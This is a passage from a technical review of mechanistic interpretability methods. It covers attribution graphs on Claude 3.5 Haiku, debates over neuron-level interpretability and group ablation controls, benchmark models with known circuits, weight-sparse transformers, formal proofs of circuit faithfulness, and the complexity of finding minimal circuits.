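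$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big) \qquad\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the real MLP output, plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder had 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku, with only about a hundred active at any token.

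Substituting the features for the MLP blocks gives a replacement model that, on its own, roughly copies the original. For the 18-layer model, the best version had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Errors also build up across layers because each layer's features receive slightly wrong inputs from earlier layers.

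To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version, the local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights, its normalization factors and the output of every MLP block.
2. Replace the MLP blocks with the features. At each layer and token, add the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction as a constant, called the error term.
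3. Fix the attention weights and normalization factors at their recorded values.

The local replacement model reproduces the original model's output exactly on that prompt, however bad the features are, because the error terms make up the difference. Suppose an MLP block writes 10 in some direction and the features write 7, so the error term is 3. If an intervention earlier in the network would lower the real output to 4 and the features' output to 5, the error term would still be 3, and the local replacement model would write 8 instead of 4. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to the error of a Taylor approximation away from its starting point.

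### Why the attributions are exact

The nodes of an attribution graph are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the output logits. The weight of an edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the gradient of $t$'s input with respect to $a_s$, with attention and normalization held fixed. This has the same form as attribution patching with zero as the source activation, apart from the sign. Here, however, the score is not an estimate. The features have replaced the curved MLP blocks and everything else between two features is fixed, so the relationship is a straight line. The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold:

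$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Suppose a feature with a threshold of 1.5 receives 1.0 from another feature, 0.6 from a token embedding and 0.4 from an error term. Its input is 2.0, so it is active. Removing the other feature lowers this input by 1.0, the amount given by the edge. This puts the input below the threshold, so the receiving feature switches off and its activation falls from 2.0 to 0. The edges are therefore exact for a feature's input, but effects that pass through several features can still be nonlinear.

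More accurate gradients can't improve these edges. The remaining uncertainty is whether the original model responds to changes as the local replacement model does, a property that Ameisen and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness. One reason to check is that the cross-layer design lets a feature write to many layers at once. This makes circuits much simpler, but it also means a single edge may stand for something the model does in several steps.

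Error terms are another gap because they have no incoming edges, so a graph can't show what produced them. If most of the influence on an answer came from error terms, the graph would explain little, even though the sums would still be exact.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges still remain, so they group related features by hand. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. The simplified diagrams therefore depend partly on the researchers' judgement of which differences between features matter.

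### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Given "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95. Its attribution graph has three main paths, which differ in precision. In one, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of last digits, which promotes sums ending in 5. The other two use the approximate size of the numbers and lead to features for a sum of about 92. Together, the features for "about 92" and "ends in 5" point to 95.

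The features for particular pairs of digits, which Ameisen and colleagues call lookup table features, follow from a constraint on the architecture. A feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus one from the second, up to a constant. If $h(x, y)$ is its input for the sum $x + y$, then

$$h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)$$

A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two digits, so the computation needs an intermediate step. The same constraint applies to the model's own neurons, so the step is less likely to be an artifact of the transcoder.

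Ameisen and colleagues then tested the graph by intervening on the original model. They set each group of features to the negative of its normal activation and measured the effect on later groups and on the answer. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features also suppressed the features for the digit pair and for sums ending in 5, but left the approximate size mostly intact. The model now answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for approximate size disrupted the estimate of the sum but not the last digit.

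This is good evidence that the two kinds of path are separate, because each intervention affected the path it should have and left the other intact. The particular wrong answers are weaker evidence. If removing the 6 makes the model add 9 to itself, removing the 9 should make the last digit that of 6 + 6, giving 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into these numbers.

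The interventions are also quite unnatural. Changing an activation from 2 to −2 is twice as large a change as ablating it, and JumpReLU with a positive threshold never produces a negative activation. In another example, Ameisen and colleagues chose the range of layers for each intervention that most reduced the right answer's logit, so the reported effects are the largest they could get. Across all their examples, they describe the interventions as generally qualitatively consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

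### Attention and other limits

An attribution graph shows what information attention moves between tokens, but not why the model attends to those tokens. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contains paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but shows little influence from "National" on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this word mainly affects where the model attends. An attribution graph would also leave out the effect of the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, as relevance patching does.

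The follow-up interventions have the same limitation because they keep the attention weights at their original values. If suppressing a feature would normally change the answer by redirecting attention, these experiments would not detect that effect.

*Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026), a forum post from November 2026, is a later attempt to include attention. It replaces both the attention heads and the MLP blocks of GPT-2 with learned features. Separate transcoders reconstruct each head's queries and keys from roughly 10 to 20 active features per token, which should make it possible to trace an attention weight back to pairs of features. But GPT-2 is far smaller than Haiku, and the replacement has more parts that can introduce errors.

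Each graph also covers only one prompt. To describe how features interact in general, Ameisen and colleagues computed a virtual weight $V_{st}$ for each pair, which measures how far what $s$ writes to the residual stream matches what $t$ reads. Many large virtual weights turned out to connect features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues therefore weighted them by how often the features are active together:

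$$V_{st}^{\text{weighted}} = V_{st}\, \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}$$

This removes many meaningless connections and makes the strongest ones easier to interpret. However, a tiny virtual weight can now rank high if the two features it connects are often active together, so the ranking partly reflects correlations in the text.

According to *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the method from Knowledge Atlas, features that prevent an output are also harder to interpret, and graphs give satisfying insight for about 25% of prompts. Published examples are therefore likely to be clearer than a typical graph. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a library for finding feature circuits that also works through Neuronpedia's graphical web interface, so more researchers can now check this themselves.

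### Eighteen neurons and the Lion King

Ameisen and colleagues note that researchers can build attribution graphs from a model's own neurons instead of a transcoder. This avoids reconstruction error, because no second network has to imitate the model. The usual objection is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret.

Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026. His working hypothesis is that neurons are mostly understandable as they are. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but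 thezvi points out that the two figures are not directly comparable. GPT-2 XL, the model in the 2023 project, allows a closer comparison. Cammarata now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose. He also worries that researchers who understand some of what a neuron does may still miss another role it plays in combination with other neurons.

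In a follow-up paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also found that a language model given a written description of a neuron could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, since most of it has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. A harder test would use passages on the same subject where the neuron doesn't fire.

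Cammarata's essay also describes an experiment on a group of neurons. Qwen3-32B correctly answers "Scar" to a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. An attribution graph for this riddle contained a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons. When Goodfire removed them, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When Goodfire instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91.

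In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) accepts that Goodfire's experiment is causal and has an appropriate control. But the control, which uses random neurons, only rules out the possibility that removing any 18 neurons would have the same effect. It doesn't show that all 18 of the chosen neurons are necessary, that no other group would have the same effect, or that the neurons carry information about *The Lion King*. Yavuz adds that the public write-up doesn't report how Goodfire chose the size of the group, what it substituted for the neurons' activations, or how subsets of the group behave.

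### A group that passed the usual checks

Yavuz investigated these questions in smaller models, using groups of 12 neurons. Such a group has $2^{12}$ = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test every one. He ranked neurons by attribution patching and then measured the effects of individual neurons. Each group combined the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by gradient score. He intervened only at the last token of the prompt.

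He measured the logit difference, which he calls the margin and writes as $m$. The effect of intervening on a set of neurons $S$, relative to the clean margin $m_0$, is

$$\frac{m_0 - m(S)}{m_0}$$

A value of 1 means that the two answers tie, and the answer flips above 1.

In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities with two options each, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Zeroing the 12 selected neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons hardly changed it. Zeroing a subset of the selected neurons had almost exactly the summed effect of zeroing each of its neurons alone ($R^2 = 0.99$). The subsets ranked nearly the same when Yavuz rephrased the questions (rank correlations of at least 0.96). On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons lowered the margin by 24%.

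When Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the margin changed by 1% or less. The activations are nearly the same for every question: their typical magnitude is 2.53, and they typically differ by only 0.12 from their average on the other questions. Zeroing therefore changes a neuron's activation about 20 times as much as substituting its value from another question, so an effect from zeroing doesn't by itself show that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

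The model depends on these neurons having roughly their usual values, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about any particular question. They may support something that all the questions share, such as the two-option format. The same neuron was strongest for all ten questions, even when he swapped the order of the options.

Unlike the Lion King neurons, this group never changed an answer, and none of its 4,096 subsets lowered the margin by even half. It still passed a random-neuron control and worked on rephrased prompts and new questions, even though it showed no sign of question-specific content.

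### Turning Scar into Simba with fewer neurons

For the second study, Yavuz wrote 20 questions that require two facts. One was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model must identify Simba, which Yavuz calls the bridge, before it can answer "Scar". He patched in activations from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", whose answer is the bridge.

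He tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They knew almost all the individual facts, but answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 two-step questions correctly when the questions were in their main wording. When they failed, they typically answered with the bridge. "Simba" is the kind of error these models make without intervention, so an ablation might produce it just by disrupting the second step.

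The table covers the questions that each model answered correctly by a sufficient margin. "Flip" means that the first token of the bridge received a higher logit than the first token of the right answer.

| Result | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by the 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Generated answer began with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
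| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median size of the smallest subset that flips the answer | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Smallest such subset for the Lion King question | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Flipped questions where two disjoint subsets each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

A few neurons were usually enough, and in 17 of the 28 questions that flipped, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer. This can happen even if the neurons don't back each other up like the name movers in GPT-2 small. Suppose each of the 12 neurons independently lowers the margin by 0.5. If the clean margin is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and many pairs of such sets are disjoint. If the model is more confident and the clean margin is 4, flipping the answer takes nine of the same neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap.

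The results fit this pattern. Disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a clean margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after looking at some of the data, so he treats this comparison as exploratory. The effects of individual neurons were also mostly additive, although a subset's effect was on average about 20% smaller than the sum of its neurons' individual effects.

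Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets from the logits alone, without checking what the model would write. He did check the model's answers for four subsets of four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B on the Lion King question. Each subset made the model answer "Simba", but all four shared two neurons. His counts could also miss alternatives, because he searched only within the 12 selected neurons.

These groups were much more specific than the one in the first study. On the questions for which Yavuz selected them, their median effect was 1.5 to 1.9 times the clean margin, depending on the model. On other questions, with activations patched in from the matching simpler question, the median effect was only 0.09 to 0.18 times the margin.

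But patching the groups with activations from an unrelated two-step question still lowered the margin by about 0.85 to 0.92 of its clean value. Those activations carry no information about the original question's bridge, yet they bring the model close to changing its answer on a typical question. Yavuz concludes that part of the effect is general disruption and doesn't claim that the neurons encode only the bridge.

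The choice of source prompt further complicates the interpretation. At the last token of "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", the model is about to say "Simba". Activations from that position might carry the intermediate fact, or they might only promote "Simba" as the next token. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct behaves somewhat like the second case, promoting "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

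Shone and Dunlap also report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which seems to conflict with the small subsets here. However, Yavuz's models often had low confidence in their answers, and his patches made an error they were already prone to more likely.

### Controls for group interventions

Yavuz recommends a content-matched control in addition to random neurons. This control keeps the same neurons but replaces their activations with those from a prompt of the same kind with different content. For the Lion King neurons, that prompt could be a riddle about another film. If the model still answered "Scar", the neurons would probably be supplying something common to such riddles, as in the capitals study.

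If the answer changed, the result would be harder to interpret, because activations from another film can also cause what Li and Janson call spoofing. Using the neurons' average activations over many riddles should reduce this problem but may not remove it. It would also help to check whether the model with the neurons removed can still answer simpler questions about *The Lion King*.

Yavuz also suggests reporting the sizes of the subsets that can change the answer, together with the clean margin. Without the margin, readers can't tell whether a small subset changes the answer because its effect is large or because the margin was already small. An 18-neuron group has 262,144 subsets, 64 times as many as his groups, but testing a random sample of subsets of each size would show roughly how the effect grows with size. Several random control groups per question would be better than the one he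 drew.

Yavuz's own results are pilot-scale, with at most 11 questions per model in the second study. Choosing neurons mainly for their individual effects could miss those that matter only in combination, and intervening at the last token leaves out computation at earlier positions. The lower numerical precision in the second study introduced errors of up to 0.5 logits, enough to hide small interactions. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons because Qwen3-32B was too large for his GPU memory, and he doesn't claim to refute the result.

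## Models whose circuits are known in advance or can be proved

Yavuz could show that a few neurons change a model's answer, but he couldn't check them against the neurons Qwen or Llama relies on, because nobody knows which those are. Tests on GPT-2 small have a similar problem, because the reference circuit is itself a research result. Some researchers therefore build models around a circuit they have chosen, or train models whose circuits are small enough to read in full. Others try to prove that a circuit matches its model.

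### Building in the answer

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP into transformer weights. RASP is a language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLP blocks can do. Every part of the compiled model has a known purpose, so the correct circuit follows from the program.

However, compiled models look little like trained ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, and that no two of its features share the same neurons or directions. A search method could therefore do well on a compiled model and fail on an ordinary one.

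Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to follow known circuits. Their collection has 86 small models, 85 of them based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. They assign each step of the program to a component of the new model, such as a randomly chosen head in the corresponding layer, and leave the other components unassigned. Training then minimizes three losses:

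- **Behaviour.** The model should give the right output on ordinary inputs.
- **Interchange.** An interchange intervention on an assigned component should have the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the program.
- **Strictness.** Replacing the activation of an unassigned component should not change the output.

Suppose the program doubles a number and then adds 1, and one head is assigned to the doubling. On an input of 3, the output should be 7. Replacing that head's activation with its activation on an input of 5 should change the output to 11. Replacing any unassigned head's activation in the same way should leave the output at 7.

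Earlier researchers used only the first two losses. Gupta and colleagues found that in models trained this way, components outside the intended circuit also affected the output. With the strictness loss, they trained their main models until every intervention on the validation data gave the required result.

Even so, how accurate the known circuits appear depends on the type of ablation. With mean ablation, only components in the circuit affected the output, but with zero ablation, others did too. The strictness loss allows a component outside the circuit to contribute a constant, which only zero ablation removes. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, though they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

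### How the search methods did

Gupta and colleagues compared several search methods on 16 of these models, scoring each by the area under the ROC curve for the circuit's edges. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no statistically significant difference between them, though 16 models may be too few to reveal a small one. ACDC clearly beat a method that learns which nodes to keep ($p \approx 0.0004$), whereas tests on hand-found circuits had not shown which of these two methods was better.

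Plain EAP did poorly. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect accuracy. An ROC score depends only on how the edges are ranked, so the gradients must have shrunk unevenly, leaving some important edges ranked too low. EAP-IG may have avoided this because the output changes more steeply at the blended inputs it uses.

On one model, Case 33, every method except plain EAP outperformed ACDC. Gupta and colleagues left the explanation for future work.

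These rankings may not hold even for other models with known circuits. On the indirect-object model in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, plain EAP did about as well as EAP-IG with blended inputs.

### Training with almost no connections

Another approach is to make circuits easier to find without choosing them in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in every matrix after each training step and setting the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places.

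They tested the models on 20 tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. The models' circuits are very detailed. Each edge is a single nonzero weight, and each node is a neuron, a channel within an attention head, or a point where a component reads or writes one channel of the residual stream.

Gao and colleagues find a circuit by giving each node a switch and training the switches by gradient descent to reduce both the task error and the number of nodes left on. A node that is off takes its average value over the training text. They look for the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the right token. Before measuring the loss, they rescale and shift the circuit's output logits, though they say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. The loss therefore measures how well the circuit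 separates the two answers, but not whether its confidence matches the model's.

At every target loss, training these switches produced much smaller circuits than keeping the nodes with the highest gradient attributions. Gradient attribution scores each node separately, whereas training the switches accounts for how the remaining nodes work together.

Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar training loss. Keeping only a circuit preserved task performance, and ablating only that circuit severely reduced it, so the circuits passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

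### A circuit that closes strings

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. At the opening quote, a neuron in the first MLP block becomes positive for either kind of quote. A second neuron becomes positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening quote.
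3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value. It copies this to the last token, where the sign determines which closing quote the model predicts.

The four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The account also treats the head's query as a constant. When Gao and colleagues fixed the query on all the training text, the loss rose by 0.000026 per token, about 18% of the 0.000147 increase when they removed the head's output. The head therefore probably uses its query for something else on other text.

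A second circuit counts brackets so that the model can close a nested list with two and a flat list with one. The circuit measures nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two open brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full sparse model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a faithfulness score because the prediction was about the whole model and about prompts that Gao and colleagues had not used to find the circuit.

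### Doubts about the sparse circuits

Gao and colleagues say that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing allows irrelevant nodes to take values from any training text, and in early experiments this condition was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

They still prefer mean ablation to patching between matched prompts, because patching can miss part of a circuit. One task requires the model to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them never changes the name and misses the part of the circuit that copies it to the end of the prompt, even though the model needs that part.

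A follow-up post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't reflect the model's "true computations". This can happen because the search method rewards a circuit for solving the task, whether or not it does so the way the full model does. With so many possible subsets of nodes, some may solve the task differently from the full model.

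Two later papers extend the evidence for sparse models. *Sparse Transformer* tested 15 further prompts in a model trained on simple stories. For 14 of them, it found circuits of at most 50 neurons with a faithfulness of at least 0.95. The median circuit had 12 neurons. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have a meaning outside any particular task, unlike in dense models.

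Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, for both training and use, as dense models of comparable ability. Removing more weights makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes circuits smaller and the model more capable, but they have not managed to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

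### Proving that a circuit matches its model

Every faithfulness score so far comes from a finite set of prompts and substitute values. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit stays close to its model over a continuous range. They offer two guarantees. Let $f_G(z)$ be the full model's output on input $z$, and $f_C(z \mid \alpha)$ the circuit's output when everything outside it has the values $\alpha$. Input robustness requires

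$$\|f_C(z \mid \alpha) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the range } Z$$

with $\alpha$ fixed, for example at zero. The range usually consists of all inputs within a small distance of some chosen examples, and $\delta$ is the largest difference allowed. Patching robustness instead fixes the input $x$ and varies the substitute values:

$$\|f_C(x \mid \alpha) - f_G(x)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \alpha \text{ that some input in } Z \text{ can produce}$$

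Testing a circuit on sampled inputs can miss errors at nearby inputs. Suppose a model computes $x + 10 \max(0, x - 1)$ and the circuit keeps only the first term. The model and circuit agree at $x = 1$ but differ by 1 at $x = 1.1$. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the circuit passes a test at $x = 1$ but isn't robust over the range from 0.9 to 1.1.

The proof uses a verifier, a program that calculates bounds on a network's output for a range of inputs. Hadad and colleagues join the model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network and check whether any permitted input can make the two outputs differ by more than $\delta$. For input robustness, the model and the circuit receive the same input. For patching robustness, they can receive different inputs, and the model supplies the activations for everything outside the circuit. In the example, the verifier would calculate that the difference lies between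 0 and 1, which is too large.

The experiments used a verifier called α-β-CROWN on small image-recognition networks. The search works like ACDC, removing one neuron or image filter at a time. One version tested each removal on sampled inputs, and the other required a proof. The table shows the average circuit size for input robustness and the percentage of circuits found by sampling that turned out to be robust.

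| Images | Size, sampled | Size, proved | Robust to inputs, sampled | Robust to patching, zeros | Robust to patching, means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 46.4% | 33.3% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 38.0% | 40.5% |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 57.1% | 63.3% |

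All the circuits in the proved version are robust, because the search accepts no others. They are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, so a few extra components are often enough to make a circuit robust. A single bad point anywhere in the range disqualifies a circuit, so the 9.5% figure doesn't mean that the other circuits fail on most inputs.

The sampled searches took less than a second on average, while the proofs took between 3 and 90 minutes on networks far smaller than a language model. Hadad and colleagues say that verification remains limited for state-of-the-art models.

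### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers often call a circuit minimal when their search can't remove anything more. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades, using a toy network with two inputs that are each true or false. Its output combines six components by XOR (which is true when an odd number of its inputs are true):

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2$$

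Equal terms cancel, so the network's output is simply $x_2$. All the circuits in the table compute it correctly.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
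| Cardinally minimal | No correct circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ |

The locally minimal circuit would still work if $v_2$ and $v_3$ were removed together, because they cancel. A search that removes one component at a time would never find this smaller circuit.

Such a search does reach a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Suppose the search keeps a component because the circuit was unfaithful without it. Removing other components as well can't make that circuit faithful, because adding them back would then turn a faithful circuit into an unfaithful one.

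Ordinary faithfulness scores are not monotonic, so a larger circuit can score worse than a smaller one. In GPT-2 small, the cruder indirect-object circuit matched the model's logit difference more closely than the circuit with more heads. Hadad and colleagues prove that their combined guarantee is monotonic if the patching range covers the input range and any two partial sets of achievable activations can be combined into another achievable set. The second condition is hard to meet because a single input determines all of a network's activations together.

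A monotonic test also allows a lower bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit. The bound comes from blocking sets, which are groups of components that a faithful circuit can't lose all at once, so every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each. If the blocking sets are $\{a\}$, $\{b, c\}$ and $\{c, d\}$, a faithful circuit needs at least two components, and $\{a, c\}$ is the only candidate of that size. Some circuits from the ordinary search matched their lower bound, which proves that no smaller faithful circuits exist.

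### Why finding the smallest circuit is hard

Probably no algorithm can efficiently find the smallest circuit in every network. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study how the work of finding circuits grows with network size. They prove that one such problem is NP-complete: finding at most $u$ neurons that reproduce a network's output on a single input when the other neurons are set to zero. No known algorithm solves every case of this problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

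Requiring the circuit to work on all possible inputs makes the problem even harder. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of efficient approximation to the smallest circuit. They prove similar results for finding small sets of neurons to ablate or patch.

But a quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find by binary search, because the full network works and the empty one doesn't. The search puts the neurons in any order, removes the first half and tests the result. If the circuit works, the search removes half of the remaining neurons. If it doesn't, the search restores half of those just removed. Repeating this leads to one neuron whose removal breaks the circuit. With 1,000 neurons, the search takes about 10 tests.

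Adolfi and colleagues argue that because ACDC runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the hard problems but is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Such circuits can contain many unnecessary parts, like the edges that Shi and colleagues could remove from the indirect-object circuit. The same argument applies to EAP and EAP-IG, which also compute their rankings in polynomial time.

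Search methods are still useful despite these results. Finding the smallest circuit for one input may be hard, but checking a proposed circuit on that input takes a single run. Researchers can also translate the single-input problem into a standard logic problem, for which good solvers exist. Testing whether a behaviour survives every combination of ablations is feasible if there are only a few candidate components, such as possible backup heads.

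The proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. They analyse networks of plain neurons, not whole transformers, though the results also apply to searches for neurons within a transformer's MLP blocks.

### From special models to ordinary ones

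Some evidence suggests that sparse models and ordinary dense models work in similar ways. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, both tended to predict the same tokens poorly, and the correlation was about as strong as between dense models trained from different random starts. Both also made the bracket error.

Gao and colleagues tested the connection between sparse and dense models more directly by training one alongside the other, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. When they changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model and passed the change through a bridge, the dense model gave a much higher probability to the other closing quote. The effect was weaker in a second example. The dense model responds to the translated signal, but this doesn't show that it has the same circuit, because they trained the bridges to make such translations work.

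*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) starts from existing models and trains them further to make their attention connections sparse. In one comparison, the circuit shrank from 61 heads to 9. Across tasks and models, circuits that explain 90% of the prediction had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. However, the further training may have simplified the computation itself, in which case the smaller circuit wouldn't describe the original model.

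The main doubt is that a method may succeed on these models because they lack many of the problems that defeat it elsewhere. The strictness loss prevents components outside the circuit from affecting the output, so it leaves little room for backup heads there. Sparse training discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons. Gao and colleagues also suggest that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

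Gupta and colleagues claim only that a method which fails on the small models in their collection won't give faithful results on large ones. Even this seems too strong, because plain EAP may have failed due to the unusually small gradients that training produced in these models. Plain EAP found fairly faithful circuits in several ordinary language models in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues.

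According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), there is no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real-world transformers. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) comes closer by adding small trainable modules to an existing model and training a new behaviour into them. The training examples that teach the behaviour are labelled and can change only a reserved set of units in the modules, while all other examples can change every unit. Ablating the reserved units on new prompts then tests whether the behaviour depends on them.

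This method determines which region must contain the circuit, but not which units in that region form it. Some reserved units may suppress the behaviour, so the full set can fail a sufficiency test that a subset passes. The paper therefore scores a search by whether it finds a working circuit inside the region, not by how many units match a predefined list.
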